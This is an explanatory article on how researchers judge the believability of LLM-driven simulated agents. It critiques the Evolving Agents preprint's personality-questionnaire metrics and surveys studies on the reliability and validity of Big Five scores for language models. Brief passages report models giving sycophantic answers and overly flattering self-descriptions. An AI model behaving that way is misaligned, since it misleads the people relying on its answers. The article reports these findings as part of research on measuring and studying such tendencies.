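# Evaluating the believability of LLM-driven agents: human observers and operational-log metrics

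## Believability, agent logs and the Evolving Agents study

An LLM-driven agent is a simulated character whose plans, actions and speech come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A typical simulation places a group of these characters in a small virtual town, gives each a name, an occupation and a few acquaintances, and runs for several simulated days. Researchers use these agents to populate games, rehearse difficult conversations, try designs on imaginary users and explore ideas from social science. They usually want the agents to be believable, and some also claim that observers can see the agents' personalities develop during a simulation.

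Researchers can support such claims with two kinds of evidence. They can show people the agents' behaviour and ask for a judgment, or they can compute log metrics, which require no human observers. Log metrics are numbers calculated from the operational log, the simulation's record of each agent's plans, actions, conversations, memories and personality description. *Evolving Agents*, a preprint by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), uses both kinds of evidence on one system, so the two can be compared directly.

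### What "believable" means

The term "believability" comes from the character arts, where a believable character seems alive and acts sensibly enough for the audience to accept the fiction. It has nothing to do with honesty and little to do with realism, so a cartoon character like Bugs Bunny can be believable. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021) traces the idea in computing to Joseph Bates, who in 1994 tied it to the illusion of life and the suspension of disbelief.

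Games researchers then needed a form of believability they could test. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues found no generally agreed definition and distinguished two senses. Character believability means that someone believes the character is real, while player believability means that someone believes a human is controlling it. In their example, Super Mario Bros, nobody takes Mario for a living being, but a bystander can well believe that a person is pressing the buttons. They also asked "believable for whom", since experienced players know how game software tends to behave and detect it more easily than novices do.

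Believability here is the degree to which an observer finds an agent's behaviour like that of a real person or of a convincing character. These two senses tend to overlap with LLM-driven agents, but they can lead to different judgements. Someone who reads a record of an agent's week might find a vivid, slightly theatrical character convincing, yet doubt that a real person lived that week.

Believability is easy to confuse with perceivable change, which is change an observer can notice, whether or not they find it realistic. If an agent avoids company on Monday and runs for mayor on Wednesday, the change is perceivable, but few readers would believe it. An agent that behaves the same way on both days is believable without showing any perceivable change.

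Believability also differs from accuracy and consistency. In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) screened 1,676 papers on role-playing agents and analysed the 122 that described an evaluation. They distinguish "external alignment", a match with real human behaviour or another outside truth, from "internal consistency", a match between an agent's behaviour and the traits its designers gave it. Testing accuracy requires a record of real people for comparison, while testing consistency requires only the agent's description and its behaviour. Believability depends on an observer, who may find an agent believable even if it resembles no actual person.

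Current scoring instructions often treat consistency as part of believability. Two papers do this in their prompts for an LLM judge, a language model that rates agents in place of a human observer. *Sentipolis* (2026) has the judge check first for naturalness (whether the agent confuses its identity with someone else's, repeats others without reason, or flatters too much) and then for whether its personality and values stay steady across the conversation. The later *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) has the judge do much the same two analyses and give a single score from 0 to 10. This is reasonable for a fixed character, but if an agent's personality is supposed to change, a judge following such instructions could mark down the development the designers wanted.

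*Perceived AGI* (2026) argues that believability and capability are separate properties, since a highly capable assistant can still fail to come across as anyone in particular. It also warns against equating believability with maximum human likeness.

All this makes believability hard to compute. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* questions the result of a 2012 attempt by Acampora and colleagues to score bots in a capture-the-flag game from match statistics. They assumed that a believable bot would get a middling score and prolong the match. The bot they rated most believable had the lowest score and the longest match. The statistics were objective enough, but the assumption linking them to believability was weak, and every log metric depends on an assumption of this kind.

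### How an agent works and what its log contains

Most current agents derive from the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which ran 25 characters in a virtual town called Smallville. In July 2026, *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* still called that design the modern reference architecture for believable LLM agents.

Each agent starts from a one-paragraph persona text that states the character's job, family, friends and inclinations. The software splits the paragraph into separate statements and stores them as the agent's first memories. From then on, it adds a line of plain English for everything the agent does or observes, along with the times the line was created and last used. Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream.

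The list soon grows too long to hand to the model in full, so before each decision the software picks out the memories that seem most useful. It scores every memory as

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

with all three weights set to 1 and each component rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so before rescaling an untouched memory keeps about 89 percent of its recency after a day and 43 percent after a week. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model itself assigns: tidying a room got a 2, asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the situation at hand. The top-scoring memories go into the prompt.

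To plan an agent's day, the model first writes a rough outline, then breaks it into smaller and smaller pieces. At each step of the simulation, it writes a sentence describing what the agent is doing, which the game engine turns into movement on the map. The software triggers a reflection when enough important events have accumulated, which happens two or three times a simulated day. It gives the model the 100 most recent memories and prompts it for general questions they could answer. The software then retrieves material on those questions, and the model writes down conclusions, such as that a student is devoted to his research. These conclusions go back into the memory stream and can shape later plans.

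Saying that an agent "plans" or "remembers" is shorthand for these steps. Park and colleagues themselves compare their agents to animated Disney characters and add that believable behaviour does not imply genuine agency.

The Evolving Agents system records all this in a log. The following extract is invented, but it contains the kinds of records the system produces. The agent is Mara, a shy nursing student.

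| Simulated time | Kind of record | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2, 07:00 | Plan | 16:00 to 17:00, café, goal "social": tea with Tomas, ask about the choir |
| Day 2, 16:05 | Action | Mara takes the table by the window and waits |
| Day 2, 16:05 | Feeling | Nervous. I almost stayed in my room. |
| Day 2, 16:40 | Conversation summary | Tomas described the choir; Mara asked how many people come |
| Day 2, 23:00 | Long-term memory | Talking about singing was easier than I expected |
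| Day 2, 23:00 | Insight | I keep away from groups more out of habit than dislike |
| Day 2, 23:00 | Personality description | Old: "quiet, avoids groups." New: "quiet, will join a group if a friend is there." |

A human observer would read the whole extract and form an impression of Mara, while a log metric would use only a small part of it. A program might count how many of her plans have the goal "social" each day, or turn the last row into personality scores, and it would ignore the window table and the tea. Language models wrote every row, including the feeling, so the log shows that the model produced the word "nervous" at 16:05 but gives no evidence of an inner state.

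### Personality scores, and how to judge a measurement

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five, a set of broad traits: extraversion (outgoing or reserved), agreeableness (warm or antagonistic), conscientiousness (organised or careless), neuroticism (prone to worry and low mood, or calm) and openness (curious and imaginative, or conventional). Each trait is a scale rather than a type, so everyone has a position on all five.

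The BFI-44, or Big Five Inventory, is a common way to measure the Big Five personality traits. Respondents rate 44 short statements about themselves from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with eight to ten statements for each trait. Some statements are worded in the opposite direction (agreeing that one is reserved counts against extraversion), so the scorer reverses those ratings before averaging or adding up the ratings for each trait. An LLM-driven agent can base its answers only on what the software puts in the prompt, whereas a person draws on years of familiarity with their own habits.

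Any such measure can be unreliable, invalid or both. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed. A bathroom scale that reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within one minute is unreliable. Its noise floor, the amount its readings vary when nothing relevant has changed, is several kilograms, so it can't detect the loss of one. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but wrong. Psychologists established the BFI-44's reliability and validity on people, and neither automatically carries over to text from a language model.

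An ablation is a version of a system with one or more parts removed, which researchers run to see what those parts contribute. Park and colleagues compared their full agents with versions that lacked access to one or more of memory, reflection and planning. If the result gets worse when researchers remove a single part, that part contributed to it, but removing three at once shows only their combined effect.

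### The Evolving Agents preprint

Li and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai wanted to help designers, who might observe simulated users as they would real ones. They criticized earlier agents for having fixed personalities, which made each simulated day repeat the last. Their architecture combines a Behavior system, which plans and acts, with a Personality system, which processes what happened and revises the agent's character.

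Both halves use a five-part character description. Basic information, such as age and profession, never changes. Current state covers the character's present life and mood. Traits describes the character in terms of the Big Five. Conflict lists contradictions within the personality, and preference ranges from an ultimate goal to hobbies and favourite places.

In the morning, the Behavior system gives the model this description, the agent's memories and a list of places, and the model returns a schedule. Each item has a goal from a fixed list of categories such as learning, relaxation or exercise, which Li and colleagues included partly to make patterns of behaviour easy to summarise later. Agents can invite one another to meet, and the model writes reasons for accepting or declining. During the day, the Emotion module picks one of seven emotional states for each action and adds a first-person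 sentence about it. A large mood swing makes the agent reconsider the rest of its plans.

The Cognition module then selects the day's events that fit the character's concerns, moves them to long-term memory and condenses the oldest memories when space runs out. It also writes an "insight", a reflection on the whole day. Finally, Character Growth rewrites the character's description, updating state, traits, conflict and preference in turn. The next morning, the agent plans its day from the new description. In one example, Benjamin, an introverted computer science student, talks to Zoe, an agent who encourages healthy living, and his description afterwards includes the realisation that there is more to life than work and study.

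An agent's personality in this system is therefore a passage of text, so changing it means editing that text. The Character Growth prompts tell the model to fill in new personality information, and the conflict section gives it something to resolve, so the text is almost certain to change. It is an open question whether anyone would notice a difference in the agent's behavior and find it lifelike.

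Li and colleagues put forward three hypotheses:

1. The system can construct agents whose personalities differ perceivably and believably.
2. The agents' personalities undergo perceivable and believable evolution during the simulation.
3. That evolution leads to perceivable and believable changes in the agents' behaviour patterns.

They define neither adjective, and each hypothesis joins two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The second hypothesis also changes between sections. It is about the agents' personality *descriptions* in the introduction but about their personalities in the evaluation. A log is enough to show that a description has changed, but showing that a personality has changed requires first defining what an agent's personality is apart from its description.

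Evolving Agents says that believability depends on human observation and subjective assessment, but that the logs can be checked for change before anyone is recruited, much as software developers run alpha and beta tests before a release. The study therefore gave the agents the BFI-44 questionnaire day after day and computed how much each agent's daily plans differed, and only then turned to human observers. This order is sensible, but the introduction counts both sets of results as preliminary confirmation of the hypotheses, which is more than log metrics used as a pre-test can support. The full system's questionnaire scores changed while those of an ablated version did not, its daily plans varied more, and observers ranked it the most human-like of four groups.

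| Group | What the observers read |
|---|---|
| 1 | The full Evolving Agents system |
| 2 | The system without its feelings, insight and Character Growth components |
| 3 | Group 2 with a simpler character description as well, like those in earlier sandbox simulations |
| 4 | A real person's record |

Li and colleagues describe the second group inconsistently. When they report the log metrics, they say the ablated version lacks insight and Character Growth. When they report the observers' results, they add "Cognitive Feelings" to the list of removed parts, yet they call the two versions consistent. It is therefore unclear whether the feelings component was running during the log comparison. In either case they removed several parts at once, so any gap between the first two groups reflects the combined effect of those parts, and the abstract's statement that all of the modules contribute to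 believability goes beyond what this design can show. They chose the ablated version because it resembled earlier architectures, including their reflection step, but the resemblance is loose because the ablated version lacks insight, the component closest to reflection in *Generative Agents*.

The study was small, and its observers judged a shorter period than its log metrics covered. The simulation had ten agents, and the metrics follow three of them, Isabella, Benjamin and Sophia, over seven days. The 30 observers read text logs of three consecutive days, for three agents and for the four groups in the table. Because the system revises the description once a day, only two revisions could show up in later behaviour within three days, compared with six within seven days.

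*Evolving Agents* (2024) first appeared on 3 April 2024, with revisions on 2 June and 17 June. The June text still has placeholders for a conference name, and no published version seems to have followed. The idea has had some uptake. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an architecture by Li and colleagues with the same three personality modules as an example of traits that develop through a feedback loop between behaviour and personality.

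The closest work to a successor is *EvoAgents*, a paper by Li, Wang and colleagues from the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. It shares three authors with the preprint but does not cite it, and it presents its framework as the first to focus on the dynamic evolution of agents' emotions and personality. Its design differs from the preprint's in that short-lived emotions feed into slower states, which feed into lasting traits. The questionnaire is the BFI-2, a later revision of the inventory. Li, Wang and colleagues compared their agents with earlier ones using automatic measures of the dialogue's sentiment, fluency and variety of wording, and used no human observers.

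## Giving agents a personality questionnaire

Li and colleagues used the BFI-44 to score each agent on five traits for each of the seven simulated days. Their metric summarizes how those scores changed over the week as a single number.

### How the metric works

In *Evolving Agents*, Li and colleagues had the model answer the same 44 questions for several of an agent's days in parallel and told it to concentrate on how the days differed. They report that giving the model only the agent's current description, and repeating the questionnaire the next day, had failed. Separate attempts gave markedly different results even when the agent's state was unchanged. They attributed this to the lack of a reference point, since a single description doesn't settle whether a fairly sociable student deserves a 3 or a 4.

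They scored the answers and averaged the daily movement:

Δ = 1 / (5(n − 1)) · Σ_d Σ_i | s(d, i+1) − s(d, i) |

Here s(d, i) is the score on trait d on day i, and n is the number of days. Five traits over seven days give 30 day-to-day differences, and the formula averages their absolute values. The mean was 4.37 for Benjamin, 6.52 for Isabella and 6.77 for Sophia, and exactly zero for the ablated versions of all three agents. Li and colleagues concluded that these data largely support their claim that the system produces personality evolution.

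The numbers have no stated unit. All three are too large to be differences between average ratings, which cannot exceed 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. They can't all be differences between raw totals either, because the mean of 30 whole-number differences must be a multiple of 1/30. To two decimals, that allows 6.50 or 6.53 but not Isabella's 6.52. Percentages are the most likely remaining interpretation, though this is a guess. They would mean that Sophia's traits moved by roughly a quarter to a third of a point a day on the original scale. Without the unit, readers can't tell whether the movement was large.

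Dropping the signs causes a more serious problem. Here are three invented weeks of extraversion scores:

| Pattern | Days 1 to 7 | Mean absolute daily change | Change from day 1 to day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 | 1 | +6 |
| One jump | 20, 20, 20, 26, 26, 26, 26 | 1 | +6 |
| Back and forth | 23, 24, 23, 24, 23, 24, 23 | 1 | 0 |

The metric gives all three weeks the same score, so an agent whose personality fluctuates around a fixed point counts as evolving just as much as one that becomes steadily more outgoing.

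Random error also adds to the total, because errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Suppose an agent never changes and its daily scores vary independently around a fixed value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected absolute difference between one day and the next is then about 1.13σ. Noise alone could produce Benjamin's score if σ were 3.9, and Sophia's if it were 6.0. Li and colleagues saw a lot of scatter when the questionnaires were separate but published no figure for it, so their results can't be compared with a measured noise level.

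*Evolving Agents* plots the daily scores for each trait, and its discussion of these scores is more informative than the summary number Δ. Benjamin, a reserved computer science student, changes slowly in the direction he is aiming for, while the neuroticism and extraversion of Sophia, a lively writer, change fast. Li and colleagues think these patterns fit the two characters. Reporting the signed change from the first day to the last alongside Δ would have kept some of this information.

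### Why the ablated agents scored zero

Answering for all the days together reduces the scatter, because the seven answers to each question now come from a single comparison. It also means the model judges how Benjamin's Tuesday differs from his Monday, rather than how talkative he is. Most people would find some differences if they were given seven of their own diary entries and seven blank questionnaires and asked to focus on what changed. A language model that follows instructions well is likely to do the same, particularly when the full system has rewritten the agent's description every night.

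*Evolving Agents* reports that the ablated agent's planner received the same initial personality settings every day, and the questionnaire presumably drew on the same text. If so, the model was comparing seven identical descriptions and should have given the same rating each time. Any system with a fixed description would score close to zero under this procedure, however lifelike its agents were.

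The exact zeros support this reading. All 90 differences (30 for each of three agents) were zero, yet the same research team had found that independent attempts from a single state varied widely. Independent answers are therefore very unlikely to produce 90 zeros, while a side-by-side comparison of identical texts would easily produce them.

The test is also partly circular, because Character Growth rewrites the part of the character description about the Big Five, and the questionnaire then asks about the Big Five. The result is a reasonable check on the software, since it shows that the nightly edits were substantial enough for a model to connect them with personality items, but it is not evidence of change beyond the text. A better control would reword the ablated agent's description each day without altering its meaning, then apply the same parallel questionnaire. If Δ rose well above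 zero, the procedure would be registering changes of wording as changes of personality. Giving the model the full system's days in random order, without dates, would test whether its answers were following an expected story of growth.

### Falling neuroticism and positive bias

Neuroticism fell in all three agents. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because language models tend to write positively, which would make it easier for agents to become calmer and more at peace with themselves. They add that agents in longer simulations could become too positive and start to resemble one another. That would be a problem for a system meant to produce diverse personalities. It also affects the metric, because if the model shifts every agent towards the same temperament, Δ counts that shift as evolution.

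Later studies make the suggestion plausible. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory to six base models, which have only learned to continue text, and to their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests and give answers people prefer. The tuned versions scored about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one and a half higher on openness. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (AAAI 2026) found that larger models also gave more favourable descriptions of themselves, sometimes beyond the range typical of human respondents.

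Telling a model to be unpleasant doesn't always remove the bias. In their January 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova used one sentence to tell each of six small or inexpensive models that it had a high or low level of a trait, then gave it a 50-item questionnaire 100 times per setting. When told they were low in agreeableness, four of the models failed to agree with the item "Insult people" in 77 to 100 percent of runs. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 3.39 on agreeableness in this setting, where a score of 1 would have matched its instructions. When told it was highly neurotic, it averaged only 3.86 on neuroticism, its weakest result among the five high settings. But GPT-4o Mini failed to agree with "Insult people" in only 1 percent of runs, so the strength of the bias depends heavily on the model.

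A constant bias towards calm answers would lower every day's score equally, so it can't explain a downward trend by itself. The trend probably also depends on the nightly rewriting of the agents' descriptions. These start out with worries and inner conflicts, and each rewrite can move the text closer to the model's usual tone. An agent that resolves a conflict will also appear less neurotic. If an agent started off unusually serene and its neuroticism rose towards the level where the others ended up, the model's default temperament would be the likely cause. Li and colleagues did not run this test, and the week's events may have played a part.

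### Evidence that the questionnaires can work

The problems so far are problems with one procedure. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) showed with 18 models, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, that a more careful procedure can get orderly results from a language model. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

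The statistics for judging a questionnaire require many respondents, but one model is only one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the prompt. Each prompt combined one of 50 short biographies (one mentions a fondness for remodelling homes, for example) with one of five ways of introducing the question and one of five ways of presenting the answer options, giving 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. For each item, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the available ratings. The model saw each item separately, so no answer could influence another. The parallel questionnaire in *Evolving Agents* works in nearly the opposite way.

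They then applied the checks psychologists use for people:

- **Internal consistency** asks whether items about one trait rise and fall together across respondents. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 when they do. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B scored in the mid to high 0.90s, while its base counterpart ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.
- **Convergent validity** asks whether two questionnaires about the same trait agree. The BFI and a 300-item inventory correlated at 0.90 on average for GPT-4o and for the largest Flan-PaLM. For the base versions of Llama 2 the correlation was about zero.
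- **Discriminant validity** asks whether scores for matching traits agree more closely than scores for different traits. The required gap was 0.40. GPT-4o managed 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.28.
- **Criterion validity** asks whether scores relate to other things as they do in people. In the larger tuned models, for example, agreeable respondents reported less aggression.

Serapio-García and colleagues also wrote prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models they tested this way, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the measured score was at least 0.80.

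This is good evidence for one step in the *Evolving Agents* argument, that a capable model's questionnaire scores can change to match a changed description. The validation leaves other steps unresolved. Cronbach's alpha measures agreement among items, not whether the same agent would get the same score tomorrow. All eleven external measures in the criterion tests were questionnaires, so a model that has learned how people's answers correlate could pass without behaving as its scores suggest. The published abstract appropriately claims reliable and valid measurement only for some models under specific prompting configurations.

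*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) disputes even the internal structure. It looked for the underlying dimensions in models' answers to human questionnaires and found them largely arbitrary and very unlike those in human answers. It concluded that the questionnaires fail psychometric scrutiny. The two results need not conflict, because the models and prompts differ, and Serapio-García and colleagues also found that many models fail. Still, a questionnaire that works on one model has to be validated again for each new model.

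### The same agent on a second try

A study of change needs a measure that gives stable results when repeated, a property psychologists call test–retest reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that this reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. If a personality score has a retest reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured behaviour can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. In people, the BFI-2 has a retest reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

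In early work on language models, *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) found limited stability over time, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found high volatility across repeated measurements. Tosato and colleagues have since studied the problem in much more detail, with 25 open-source models and over two million responses. In one experiment, they set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero and varied only the order of the BFI-44 questions, testing 250 different orders.

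Reordering alone shifted the scores. Larger models' scores varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Having a model reason step by step before answering generally made its ratings more variable, apparently because it found different justifications on different runs. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the variability about the same. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise warns that retests are still needed at a temperature of zero, and it recommends varying the prompt's wording.

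Other studies report high stability. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. The findings differ largely because of what gets averaged. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports figures for both single answers and averages. When models received the same item twice in identical prompts, they gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55. When each model's answers were averaged over 35 repeated items, the correlation between the two administrations was 0.915.

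Correlations like these also compare one model with another, so they can be very high because model A always scores as more agreeable than model B, even if both models' scores vary a little. Measuring how Benjamin changes from Monday to Tuesday is harder because the underlying model is the same on both days, the expected difference is small, and each trait score rests on eight to ten ratings. If Li and colleagues had given each day's questionnaire 25 times in separate prompts and averaged the results, they would have reduced independent noise to a fifth of its size without requiring the model to compare one day with another.

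Averaging can't remove errors that push every run in the same direction. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) reports one that matters for simulations. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to play either a "creative" character, high on every Big Five trait, or an "analytical" one, low on every trait. The agents took the BFI, wrote a personal story of about 800 words, and took the BFI again. The creative group's scores barely changed. In the analytical group, just writing the story significantly raised all five trait scores, including neuroticism, although the prompt still described those characters as emotionally stable. The scores rose less when the agents first read a story by a partner from the other group, so the partner's influence doesn't explain the shift. An agent in a simulated town processes far more new text in a week than one short story, and some of the change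 in its questionnaire scores could come from that text alone.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

People use personality tests because the scores indicate how a person tends to behave. Han and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models. They gave twelve instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. The models then played a card game that rewards and punishes risk, sorted words in a test of social bias, and rated their confidence in factual answers. They also answered moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed, which measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to someone else's opinion.

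Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The larger models did somewhat better (68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B), but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

In this part of the study, Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so its trait scores varied only with the system prompt, the temperature and repeated sampling. This is a weakness because tuned models give rather uniform self-reports, and a score that hardly varies can't predict much. Their next experiment avoids this problem by changing the traits deliberately. They gave the models an agreeable persona, written in three styles, and tested which measurements distinguished it from the default. Self-reported agreeableness did so easily,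 with regression coefficients between 3.6 and 4.4. For sycophancy, the coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and were mostly insignificant. A self-regulating persona showed the same pattern, with higher reported self-regulation and no reliable change in risk-taking.

Character Growth amounts to a new persona every night, so this bears directly on the *Evolving Agents* result. Benjamin's description can become more sociable, and his questionnaire answers can change with it, while his behaviour stays much the same. However, the description can affect his actions more directly in the simulation than in the card game, because the planner works from it. Determining whether his schedules changed requires examining the plans themselves.

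*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looked at ordinary conversation instead of laboratory tasks. The researchers used 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible replies, from a dataset in which 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. Those ratings show which replies go with which traits. For eight open models, the researchers calculated how probable each reply was and used the probabilities to rank the Big Five traits. Rankings from the full BFI-44 questionnaire agreed fairly well with those from its ten-item version, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, but their correlation with the rankings from reply probabilities was only 0.26. Ranking five traits is a coarse comparison, and individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, but the gap remained when the researchers scored the replies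 a different way. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues have a good explanation for why the questionnaire answers look so coherent. Many items practically name the trait they measure, as "has a forgiving nature" does for agreeableness. When the researchers asked models whether a BFI-44 item measured a given trait, the average F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) was 0.83. For the conversational replies it was 0.09. They then rewrote the items to be less obvious, changing "is talkative", for example, to a line about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The traits then accounted for 24 percent of the variation in the ratings, down from 49 percent. Much of the consistency that looks like a stable disposition may come from models recognising which trait an item measures. Recognising the trait would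 also make it easy for them to give flattering answers.

Besides changing when behaviour does not, an agent's questionnaire answers can stay the same while its persona fades. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared agents' self-reports with observers' ratings at several points in a conversation. The self-reports did not change systematically, but observers saw strongly drawn personas weaken.

Two studies come closer to agents that act over many steps. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had three open models play characters in the Trust Game. A player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and may return some or none of it. Beforehand, the researchers asked the models how traits such as openness would affect the amount sent. The models ranked the levels of openness in the right order every time, but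 when they estimated dollar amounts, they misjudged the share of variation due to openness by more than 50 percentage points. The models were describing characters and not themselves, but the results show that a model can correctly describe what a trait implies and still apply it quite differently when it plays the part.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used more recent models and far more behavioural data. They gathered 345,667 records of 80 models working as agents on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue, and derived six behavioural traits from a sample of the records. The correlations between these traits and the models' self-reported Big Five scores averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Even extraversion and the trait they labelled "energetic" correlated at 0.07. Agents repairing software have little occasion to be sociable,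 so the correlations might well be higher in a simulated town, but this would have to be measured.

Personality prompts show up more clearly in how agents write. In Frisch and Giulianelli's story experiment, a simple classifier could tell creative from analytical agents by their word choice with 98.5 percent accuracy, perhaps partly because some agents said in their stories that they were extroverts. When each agent read a story from the other group before writing its own, accuracy dropped to 66 percent.

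## Testing measured personality change against human change

If an agent's extraversion score rises from 3.2 to 3.5 in a week, researchers can interpret the rise only by comparing it with the noise floor and with how much people's scores change over a similar period. A rise well above the noise floor could still be many times faster than any change psychologists see in people.

Human studies usually report change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of scores across people. On the 1-to-5 scale of the BFI-44, a typical standard deviation is about 0.7 points. A d of 0.10 is therefore a rise of 0.07 points, which is less than the score would move if a single answer changed by one point.

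### Agents before and after a life event

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, made both comparisons. They wrote 100 personas by combining two genders, five world regions and ten personality types. Each type is very high or very low on one Big Five trait and moderate on the other four. The persona descriptions convey this through habits and attitudes without naming the trait. Every persona took the BFI-44, read a short notice of a life event, wrote a first-person reflection on it and took the BFI-44 again. The 11 events included graduation, promotion, divorce, retirement and a chronic illness. The main analysis covers 11 models, and the accompanying ranking, BFI-Adapt, adds three smaller open models for a total of 14.

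During the second questionnaire, the model had the event and the reflection in context, but not the persona's earlier answers. It therefore had no old ratings to adjust, which avoids one weakness of the side-by-side procedure in *Evolving Agents*.

For the human comparison, Wang and colleagues used a table of expected directions of personality change from a 2017 review by the psychologist Jule Specht. The table gives a definite direction for 27 of the 55 combinations of event and trait. For example, conscientiousness should rise after a promotion and fall after retirement.

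A persona counts as having moved on a trait if its score changes by more than 0.1. This threshold hardly filters anything, though the researchers call it conservative. Extraversion and neuroticism have eight items each, so changing one answer by one point changes the trait score by 0.125. Agreeableness and conscientiousness have nine items each, so the same change moves the score by 0.111. Any net change on these four traits therefore crosses the threshold. Openness has ten items, so a one-point change moves the score by exactly 0.1, and a persona needs a net change of two points to count as having moved.

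Three measures then describe how the personas' scores change. Suppose the event is a promotion, the trait is conscientiousness, and human scores rise afterwards. Of 100 personas, 60 score higher after the event, 15 score lower and 25 stay the same. The **match rate** is the share of personas with changed scores that moved in the same direction as humans. It excludes the 25 that stayed the same, so it is 60/75, or 80 percent.

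The other two measures use single answers. With nine items and 100 personas there are 900 pairs of answers, before and after. Say that 810 pairs are identical, 72 answers rise by one point and 18 fall by one point. The **directional consistency ratio** is the larger group of changed answers divided by all changed answers, here 72/90, or 0.80. **Weighted kappa** measures how similar the two sets of answers are, with full credit for an identical pair, three quarters for a pair one point apart and none for a pair four points apart. It then corrects for agreement by chance:

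κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is (810 + 0.75 × 90) / 900 = 0.975. If the agreement expected by chance, given the spread of ratings, is 0.70, κ is 0.92.

BFI-Adapt combines these two measures into a score for each event and trait:

κ × (2 × directional consistency − 1)

In the example this gives 0.92 × 0.60, or 0.55. If the dominant direction contradicts the human one, the score is zero. A model's final score is its average over the 27 combinations.

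Kappa drops whenever answers change, whether from noise or real development, so a model scores best by changing few answers, all in the same way. The formula does not compare the size of the change with human change.

### Direction, size and spread

Life events changed the personas' scores, but not selectively. For combinations of event and trait where human studies document a direction of change, the median share of personas whose scores changed was between 44 and 84 percent, depending on the model. Where human studies document no direction, the median was between 42 and 82 percent, and within any one model the two medians differed by no more than five percentage points. The events seem to have changed scores across the whole questionnaire rather than on the particular traits they affect in people.

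When the scores moved, the dominant direction matched the human one in 48 to 70 percent of the 27 combinations. The best model, Kimi-K2, got 19 right. If eleven people each guessed all 27 directions by tossing a coin, at least one would get 19 or more right about a quarter of the time. The models were most reliable on starting work and being promoted. After a promotion, conscientiousness rose in 69 percent of personas and fell in 5 percent (medians across models). Every model was wrong about retirement, after which conscientiousness was expected to fall but rose in 64 percent of personas and fell in only 7 percent.

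The evidence that the models are wrong about retirement is weaker than it looks. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, compared four reviews of the human evidence, including Specht's, and found very little overlap. No effect appeared in all four reviews, and only five appeared in at least three: higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism after starting work, higher openness and agreeableness after divorce, and higher extraversion after starting a relationship. A fall in conscientiousness after retirement was not among them.

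All five effects are among the 27 directions that BFI-Adapt scores, so Wang and colleagues' reported medians can serve as a smaller but more reliable test. The models got both effects of starting work right. They got both effects of divorce wrong, with openness falling in 49 percent of personas and rising in 17 percent. After a new relationship, extraversion rose in 25 percent of personas and fell in 28 percent. Two out of five is a poor result, though five items are too few to rank models.

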